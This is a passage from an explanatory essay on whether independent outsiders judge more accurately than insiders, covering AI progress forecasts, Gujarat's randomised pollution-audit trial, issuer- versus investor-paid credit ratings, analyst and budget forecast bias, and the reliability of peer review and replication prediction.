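The superforecasters were much closer, and biosecurity experts came in between. But going by the medians, superforecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 8 percentage points and virologists expected 10, so they were wrong about AI's effect by similar amounts. The virologists' larger mistake was about how well beginners would do in a laboratory with or without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. The samples were small, with only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

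### Forecasts for 2026

Since mid-2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of more than 300 computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters. Its *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

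In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) reported that it was only the second of the seven to be solved. People who gave a low probability for 2027 may still be technically right, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, but those who thought AI wouldn't be capable of this work for many years were wrong.

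Coding results also came earlier than experts expected. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the measure is fairly noisy.

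The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In the spring of 2026, experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

By late 2026, AI had reached several milestones years before either group's median forecast. Specialists were less wrong than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups have been about equally wrong on these newer questions. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had, and now expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier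 than the experts did.

People who worked in AI did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, on predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for a coding test (88%, against an actual 80.9%). They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. These forecasters predicted only about a year ahead, so their record can't fairly be compared with the 2022 tournament's.

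### Did AI company staff know better?

Nobody seems to have scored frontier company staff and outsiders on the same set of resolved questions. The nearest comparison, in the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of other experts, but not all industry professionals are insiders at the leading companies. However, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

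On the Millennium problems, an insider's public statement was useful evidence. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving one of them and might do so within a year and a half. Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited this, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company's AI system solved the problem about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. Still, this is one success, and nobody has counted how often such announcements turn out to be wrong.

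Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, did take the statement seriously. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he calls it the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median. He had no private information either, but he gave more weight to what an insider had said in public.

### How a good base rate goes wrong

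A *base rate* is how often something has happened in similar cases, and forecasters often do best by using one. On the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly.

The trouble comes when the pace changes. Suppose the old pace continues in 19 of 20 fields, each with a 5% chance of a breakthrough, while the pace jumps in the other field, where the chance is 80%. A generalist who knows these proportions but can't tell which field will jump should forecast about 9% for every field. Specialists who each believe their own field has a 30% chance of jumping will forecast about 28%.

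Across all 20 fields, the generalist has a lower, and therefore better, expected Brier score than the specialist, 0.080 against 0.117. In the one field that jumps, the generalist does worse, scoring 0.66 against the specialist's 0.43. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions over a year or two, so they could have a very good record there and still have a bad one on AI.

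People can also choose the wrong base rate. Many panelists with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in the 25 years since the prize began. That rate implies about an 18% chance of another solution within five years, close to the panel's median for 2030. Mayland preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, roughly 100 years ago on average, which implies about 5%. Both figures describe how fast people had solved the problems without AI, so neither was much use once AI could do the mathematics.

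Specialists can also underestimate AI progress. A researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research writes in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that two new models performed better than he expected, and that the next one did too.

### Should the specialists' risk estimates get more weight?

People who think AI will be powerful and dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it, which is one reason to hesitate. The tournament's recruitment probably strengthened this effect. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many of the experts may have held their views before they acquired their expertise, although nobody picked them for those views, as happened with the CIA's critics in 1976. Superforecasters aren't a neutral sample either.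 Nine of the 11 AI sceptics the institute recruited for a follow-up project in 2023 were superforecasters.

The specialists predicted AI benchmarks more accurately, but that doesn't settle whose estimates of long-run risk are better. Across the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. This doesn't show that the sceptics are right, because participants who disagreed sharply about extinction had often agreed about the next few years, and we can't tell whose long-run view is better from questions on which they agreed.

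The wording of a question can also greatly change estimates of very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. Superforecasters and specialists are presumably less swayed by wording, but the institute hadn't tested them this way.

Fast AI progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk somewhat. Their answers after the tournament indicate that their median estimate of extinction by 2100 would have risen from about 0.2% to 1% if they had become certain that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. To reach the specialists' 6%, they would also have to change their minds about whether such systems would want to kill everyone and be able to, and whether people could stop them.

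## Does freedom from the insider's incentives make judgments more accurate?

The forecasters who disagreed about AI had little money at stake. Auditors and rating agencies often do, because the company they are judging pays them. If the payment distorts their judgment, changing who pays them should make them more accurate even if they learn nothing new. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to testing this.

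### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluters

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. At the time of the trial, the factory chose this firm and paid it directly.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

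Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report what happened at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
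- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the usual arrangement, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups:

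| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual arrangement | Changed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |

If the re-checks were right, at least a third of the passing readings were false under the usual arrangement, compared with at least about 8% under the changed one.

Some audit firms worked at the same time for factories that had hired them and for factories the researchers had assigned them. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the assigned factories. Because these were the same firms, better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the difference, and the firms had no special knowledge of the assigned factories. They could have reported more honestly all along, but doing so wasn't profitable.

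Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them as a package. The pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but there was no randomly chosen comparison group without bonuses. The changes probably also depended on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought them work if they hadn't been randomly assigned.

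The trial tested more than freedom from the factory's money, because the re-checks and bonuses also gave auditors a new incentive to be accurate. Independence without them might have achieved much less.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

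Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research centre to which all four economists belong. J-PAL also announced that the new guidelines require re-checks. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since included random assignment in national audit rules but left the method of paying auditors to later guidelines. Another clause seems to let auditors take assignments from the companies themselves, so the rules could still allow much of the old conflict of interest.

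### Who should pay for a credit rating?

Gujarat's auditors could measure the pollution themselves, but an outsider who takes no money from the insider often has less information. Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default, are an example. Moody's and S&P charge the companies whose bonds they rate and get private information from them. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, charges investors and relies mostly on public information.

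S&P charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issue bonds, as Moody's had done since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P switched. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

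The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This looks like a conflict of interest, though a fairly small one.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switch and interpreted it differently. He found that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and that agencies became relatively better at predicting default after they started charging issuers. He thinks the business relationship encouraged companies to share private information, so some of the optimism was justified.

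Both explanations could be partly right. An agency that rates every company slightly too high can still be better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones. Jiang and colleagues' finding about fees doesn't settle the question, because the companies that paid the most may also have shared the most information.

Direct comparisons between rating agencies that charge issuers and those that charge subscribers give mixed results. William Beaver, Catherine Shakespeare and Mark Soliman compared Moody's with Egan-Jones, in work summarised in Stanford GSB's *Research: The Bond-Rating System Isn't Broken*. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which, like Egan-Jones, charges subscribers. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares Egan-Jones with three agencies that charge issuers, including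 S&P and Fitch.

| Agencies compared | Changes its ratings sooner or more often | Steadier | Judges credit risk better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's and Egan-Jones | Egan-Jones | Moody's | Moody's |
| Moody's and Rapid Ratings | Rapid Ratings | Moody's | Rapid Ratings |
| S&P and Egan-Jones | Egan-Jones | S&P | S&P |
| Fitch and Egan-Jones | Egan-Jones | Fitch | Egan-Jones, or about equal |

Neither rating agencies that charge investors nor those that charge issuers are consistently more accurate, although the first group is consistently quicker to change its ratings and the second group's ratings are consistently more stable. The issuer-paid agencies' better information and worse incentives seem roughly to cancel out, as they also seem to when company managers' earnings forecasts are compared with outside analysts'.

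How quickly a rating should change depends partly on what customers want. Some pension funds and other large investors have to sell a bond once its rating falls below a certain grade, and selling is expensive, so they don't want ratings that move with every rumour. Traders want ratings to reflect news at once. Egan-Jones's higher rate of reversals suggests that some of its quick rating changes are noise. But a rating can also be too steady. Moody's still rated the telecoms company WorldCom as a safe investment four days before it went bankrupt. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that Moody's lagged Rapid Ratings even after they allowed for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often.

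*The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, a theoretical paper, goes further and argues that who pays for a rating determines what it measures. In its model, investors pay for as much information as possible about a company's prospects, while companies pay for ratings that also reflect their managers' effort. If this is right, comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of rating isn't quite comparing like with like.

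The speed advantage may also have shrunk. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, found that ratings from investor-paid agencies used to lead the others, but after US reforms began in 2002, each group's ratings helped predict the other's.

Private access is probably most useful when a company is hiding something. HKUST's *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025) gives the example of Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in an accounting fraud. Rating agencies with private information saw signs of trouble that many stock analysts missed, even though the companies they rate pay them. This is only one case, and WorldCom, also a fraud, is a counterexample.

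The clearest evidence that incentives distort ratings comes from inside a single agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of CDOs, which are securities backed by pools of other debts. One team at the agency assigned ratings and was close to the business side, while another monitored the ratings afterwards. Both teams were insiders, but the monitoring team had less reason to please the customer. Its judgments were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

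Investors who already know one agency's rating can still learn from a second agency's, even if neither agency is better overall. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* reports that, among companies with the same S&P rating, those that a second agency rated lower than S&P did were riskier.

### Outsiders who make other people more accurate

In the cases so far, the outsider's own judgment had to be good for anyone to benefit. Independent stock analysts seem to be an exception. Many stock analysts work for investment banks, which want business from the companies their analysts cover. Gu and Xue (2008), in *The superiority and disciplining role of independent analysts*, found that analysts without such ties made less accurate earnings forecasts. But the other analysts' forecasts were more accurate and less biased for companies that these independent analysts also covered.

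Independent analysts probably reduce bank analysts' bias through the threat of embarrassment. A bank's analyst who publishes a rosy forecast looks worse when someone with no reason to flatter the company has published a sober one. Suppose the bank's analyst has a bias of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, for a mean squared error of 25, and the independent analyst has no bias but a standard deviation of 6, for an error of 36. Replacing the bank's analyst with the independent one would increase the error. But if the independent analyst's presence cuts the bank analyst's bias to 1, the bank forecast's error falls to 17, and investors benefit even if they never read the independent forecast.

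A serious objection is that independent analysts choose which companies to follow, and they may start covering a company when it becomes easier to forecast and stop when it becomes harder. *Endogenous entry/exit as an alternative explanation for the disciplining role* (2008), a reply in the same journal issue, presents evidence of this and argues that it explains the results better. If so, the other analysts would have improved even without them.

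Xia (2014) found in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers also volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their company, especially if they had stronger reasons to hide it. New coverage by S&P had no such effect. *Does the Scope of the Sell-Side Analyst Industry Matter?* (2017) finds that changes in the number of analysts covering an industry affect the bias and accuracy of the remaining analysts.

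Egan-Jones also chooses whom to cover, so selection could account for some of this. The Gujarat trial avoids this problem because the researchers chose the factories at random. Auditors there became more truthful when they knew that somebody might repeat their measurements, and the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution. The re-checks were introduced along with the other changes, but together the results make it quite plausible that outsiders can improve insiders' behavior without knowing more than the insiders do.

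Regulators have also tried to change the incentives of the banks' own analysts. A US rule in 2000 stopped companies from privately briefing favoured analysts, and a settlement with large investment banks in 2003 tried to separate their research from their efforts to win business. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, found that the average bias in earnings forecasts fell significantly after these changes and that the median bias essentially disappeared.

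But this happened for all kinds of analysts, so the general mood after the internet bubble may have mattered as well as the settlement. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) made a better comparison, between banks that regulators had sanctioned and banks they hadn't. The favoritism in analysts' recommendations on their own bank's clients fell substantially at the sanctioned banks and persisted at the others, which is good evidence that the settlement itself had an effect.

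### Governments that forecast their own budgets

A finance minister who forecasts strong growth can promise more spending without appearing to borrow more. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Jeffrey Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They were more optimistic during booms.

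Rules against large deficits made the forecasts worse. Euro-area countries, which had promised to keep deficits below 3% of GDP, were even more optimistic than the others. In later work with Jesse Schreger, Frankel found that euro-area governments between 1999 and 2007 almost never forecast a deficit above the 3% limit, even when one followed. Private forecasters, who weren't bound by the limit, didn't make this mistake. They knew less about governments' plans, but using their forecasts in the budget would probably have reduced the official errors.

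Frankel's exception is Chile, where independent panels estimate the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, which strongly affects the government's income. The finance ministry must use those estimates in its budget. The ministry still applies its detailed knowledge of taxes and spending, but it no longer sets two assumptions that it would be tempted to exaggerate. Chile's official forecasts weren't too optimistic on average, though the copper boom of the 2000s must have helped.

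Many countries have since set up fiscal councils, public bodies that check official forecasts or make their own. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Governments that are already careful may be more willing to create a council, so the councils may not explain all of the difference.

Britain went further in 2010 and handed its official forecasts to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Ministers can no longer adjust the forecasts to suit a budget, but the office repeatedly and wrongly predicted that productivity growth would recover from its slump after the financial crisis. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1%. Its forecasters had no political reason to be optimistic. Like many other economists, they had assumed that growth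 would return to roughly its old rate, and independence from ministers did not correct this assumption.

### Why not just subtract the bias?

If governments are too optimistic by 1.5% of GDP on average, subtracting 1.5% of GDP from every forecast works very well without outsiders, provided the bias is steady. Suppose one stock analyst's forecasts are about 5 cents too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cent, and another's have no bias but a standard deviation of 4 cents. The first analyst has the larger mean squared error, 26 compared with 16, but anyone who knows about the bias can add 5 cents to each forecast and cut that error to 1.

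*Analyst Forecast Consistency* points out that if investors can see through a steady bias, an analyst may forecast low on purpose so that managers can beat the forecast and become more willing to share information. The published forecast is then wrong, but it does little harm to investors who adjust for the bias.

An estimate of the bias adds an error of its own. Suppose an insider has a constant bias b, the rest of the error has variance σ², and we estimate b by averaging n independent past errors. The average has a variance of σ²/n, so subtracting it leaves

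$$\text{mean squared error} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Without the correction, the mean squared error is σ² + b², so the correction helps only if the number of past cases, n, is greater than σ²/b². If the standard deviation σ is 6, that means more than four cases for a bias b of 3, and more than 100 for a bias of 0.6. If a danger has never materialised, there are no past cases from which to estimate the bias, so any correction is a guess.

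The bias may also differ among insiders. Suppose half of all companies report a risk honestly and half understate it by 6 points. If an analyst adds the average understatement, 3 points, to every report, the honest companies' figures become 3 points too high and the others remain 3 points too low. The average squared bias falls only from 18 to 9, and honest companies now have a reason to understate.

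Gujarat's auditors created a worse problem by reporting nearly the same number for clean and filthy factories. Under the usual arrangement, they placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit for suspended particles, such as soot, in chimney gas. Re-checks put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit, and also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. A regulator who knew the average understatement therefore couldn't correct the reports by adding it back. The euro-area forecasts that stopped just short of 3% have the same defect.

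An unbiased outsider can help to measure an insider's bias without waiting for outcomes. If both estimate the same quantities, their random errors average out over many questions, and the average gap between their estimates approaches the insider's bias. For example, if their errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 for the insider and 1.5 for the outsider, the gap on a single question has a variance of 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, which is too noisy to reveal a bias of 1. Averaged over 13 questions, the gap has a standard error of 0.5, so a bias of 1 is twice the standard error and begins to be detectable.

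This works even for disasters that never happen, provided the insider's bias is about the same on each question. But the gap measures the difference between the two judges' biases, so if the outsider is biased in the opposite direction, the insider will look more biased than it is.

### What does the outsider want?

Outsiders also have incentives that can bias their judgments. Egan-Jones doesn't depend on the companies it rates, but its subscribers own bonds, and an investor who has bet on a company's decline would welcome a downgrade. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned the agency for falsely declaring that it didn't know whether clients held such positions. In at least three cases, somebody had told the founder, who was also its main analyst, about clients' positions.

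CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment on whether this knowledge matters. Graduate business students acted as rating analysts and learned whether an important client would gain or lose if the company did well. They gave higher ratings when the client would gain and lower ratings when it would lose. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, presumably because the students expected closer scrutiny. Investor payment therefore doesn't eliminate conflicts of interest, although the students weren't professionals and the SEC case doesn't show that Egan-Jones changed any rating to please a client.

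The agency's owners can have interests too. Two large shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's rated companies in which these shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did, and that better information didn't explain the difference.

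Repeat business can bias judgments gradually. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (2011) finds that companies' average rating rises the longer they stay with an agency. Their credit quality doesn't explain the rise, which fits better with companies learning to game the agency and the agency having poor incentives. Brundage and colleagues worry that repeat business puts similar pressure on AI auditors.

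The hope of a job can bias analysts as much as fees can. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and might later work for one. Their first forecast of the year for a possible future employer was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic, so the bank looked promising early on and then had an easy target to beat. They didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them. The pattern grew stronger after regulators weakened a different bad incentive in the 2003 settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

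Critics with no clients or job prospects at stake may still be tempted to exaggerate for attention, and paying them for each fault they find would add to that temptation. Gujarat's bonuses avoided this problem because they depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks, so an auditor gained nothing by inventing violations.

Attention can also distort what readers see even when every critic is honest. Suppose ten unbiased reviewers independently estimate a risk and journalists quote only the highest estimate. If the reviewers' errors follow a normal distribution, the quoted estimate will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Choosing one reviewer before anyone knows their estimate, and committing to publish it whatever it is, would remove this bias.

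## What do peer reviewers catch without the authors' knowledge of the work?

Scientists don't pay the *peer reviewers* who judge their papers for a journal, so reviewers don't face the pressure that distorted Gujarat's pollution audits. (A reviewer may still be a friend or a rival.) But reviewers know much less about the work than its authors do, and they usually have to judge it from the authors' description.

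Researchers at the BMJ, a medical journal, planted errors in papers so they could measure what share the reviewers found. Normally this can't be measured, because nobody knows how many errors a paper contains.

### Nine planted errors

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three published reports of randomised trials. The reports were on subjects, such as medical records, that reviewers in any specialty could follow. About 600 reviewers from one journal took part, and they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

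Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that the trial hadn't assigned its participants fairly. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper spotted this error, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps because a reader can't find those from the methods section alone.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. On the next paper they reviewed, both trained groups caught an average of about three major errors per reviewer, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. This small benefit was no longer apparent six months later. About 80% of the trained reviewers had expected the training to improve their reviews.

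The experiment probably understates what reviewers can do. They knew the papers were part of a study, and some may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper. But about a quarter of the untrained reviewers didn't recommend rejecting the second paper, which had nine major errors.

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer independently finds 29% of the errors, three reviewers will together find 64%, but if they all find the same easy ones, the total stays at 29%. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* gives some idea of how much readers' findings overlap in practice. Three scientists separately read 100 trial reports, looking for contradictions that nothing in the report could explain, and a senior scientist then looked for any they had missed. Of the 479 contradictions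 the four found, 62% were noticed by only one of the three readers and 14% by all three.

On average, each reader found 46% of the known contradictions, and the three together found 93%. The 93% is probably too high, since nobody could count the contradictions that all four people missed. Still, a second and third reader clearly added a lot, even though no reader had information the others lacked.

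### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewers also have to decide whether a paper is good enough, and here they are very noisy. NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, from 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second, from 2021, and compare the two:

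| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been rejected if the conference had repeated its review. Some of the disagreements were close calls, and counting those as agreements lowers the 2021 figure from 23% to 16%. The committees agreed least on which papers were the best. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both.

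The scores also give an estimate of how noisy a single reviewer is. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at r, the average scores of two committees with k reviewers each should correlate at

$$r_{\text{committee}} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

In 2021 the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion. If each committee had three reviewers, the correlation between two individual reviewers' scores would be 0.31, and with more reviewers it would be lower. So less than a third of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects anything that another reviewer would share. The rest is noise or personal taste, and the shared part may include prejudices that the whole field holds.

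A second committee can still correct the first, even though their verdicts are noisy. The organisers ultimately rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered each to have a fatal flaw. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two other papers, which the conference accepted conditionally.

### Which published findings will hold up?

Outsiders do better at judging whether a published result is true. Researchers can test a result by *replication*, running the study again with new data. In 2018 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 21 social science experiments from the journals Nature and Science, of which 13 succeeded. Before the results were known, other researchers had bet on the outcomes in prediction markets. The final prices were on the correct side of 50% for 18 of the 21 studies, while someone who trusted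 every published result would have been right in 13 cases.

Even people with no training in the field can predict, a bit better than chance, whether a finding will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers showed 27 findings to 233 people without a PhD in psychology. The participants' predictions were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they were also told how strong the original evidence was, their accuracy rose to 67%.

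A positive result is less likely to be right when the claim was implausible to begin with. Suppose that studies detect 80% of real effects and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If half of the claims in some area are true, a positive result will be right 94% of the time. If only a tenth are true, it will be right 64% of the time. A reader who can tell which claims are far-fetched can therefore judge which published findings are more likely to be true without seeing any data.

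Specialists may not be much better than novices at predicting whether a claim will replicate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) asked both groups about claims in early papers on COVID-19 and found no significant difference in accuracy. The two groups' judgments correlated at 0.48, so they were probably responding to some of the same signs.

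The largest test so far came out in April 2026. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 social science papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 of these claims, from 164 papers. The attempts succeeded for 55% of the claims, or 49% when counted by paper.

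Two teams collected forecasts from people, one through surveys and prediction markets and the other through structured group discussion. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives their success rates as 76% and 78%, but these come from the best of several ways of turning the forecasts into predictions. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives typical figures of 73% for the markets and surveys and 68% for the discussions. These are based on only 37 replications, so either could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points.

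Three automated forecasting systems in the same programme weren't consistently effective. The programme began in 2019, though, so this isn't much evidence about current AI models.

None of these studies asked the original authors for a probability, so they don't show that outsiders would forecast better than insiders if both were asked. The closest thing to a forecast from the authors is their decision to publish the claim as true. By that standard, a reader who can pick out even some of the doubtful findings improves on the authors' judgment, despite knowing far less about how they did the work.

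### Is a well-informed friend better than a stranger?

Peer reviewers also decide which research gets funded. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) directly measures how reviewers' closeness to a topic helps and harms their judgment. It studies the committees that judge grant applications at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research.

Permanent members of these committees have more influence than temporary ones. Li compared applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of members, but by different numbers of permanent members. She judged an application's quality by the publications and citations the research later produced, whether or not the NIH had funded it.

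Li found that NIH review committees were biased toward applicants who had more influential reviewers in their own area. These applicants were more likely to win a grant than others with work of the same quality. But the committees were also better informed about those areas, and so better at telling good applications from bad ones. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, and estimates that removing these close ties would lower the quality of the research the NIH supports by 2 or 3%.

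If the informed reviewer's bias were larger, a less-informed stranger could still be the better judge. Li's result applies to one agency with its own conflict-of-interest rules, so we can't infer from it which judge will be better elsewhere. Her measure also relies on later citations from the same field, whose members may share the reviewers' tastes, so it could miss some of the bias.

In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that bias can also do harm in the longer run, because researchers who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Her estimate leaves out this effect because she treats the applications as given.

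### What can't a reader see?

A reader can often judge from a paper whether its claim is plausible and its design sound, and can check whether its numbers agree with one another. But if someone merged two data files wrongly or dropped some participants without saying so, the published paper may look normal. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on statistical mistakes in journals, points out that reviewers seldom have the data or code, so they can't check the most important parts of the analysis. They wouldn't realistically have time to either.

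This hasn't been easy to fix after publication. Researchers in the SCORE programme could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They tried to repeat the original analyses of 143 papers and got at least roughly the same result for 74%. The figure was 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

The lower figure doesn't mean those authors made more mistakes. An outsider who rebuilds a dataset may make a different choice from the authors at a step the paper doesn't describe, and then can't tell whether the mismatch is an error or a gap in the description. A reviewer who lacks the same information can raise a suspicion but will struggle to confirm it.

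Even analysts with complete access to the data have to make judgment calls. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts separately reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but their estimates were very close to the original only 34% of the time.

The programme also found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. So predicting replications well is no substitute for checking the authors' calculations, and a paper with correct calculations may still report a fluke.

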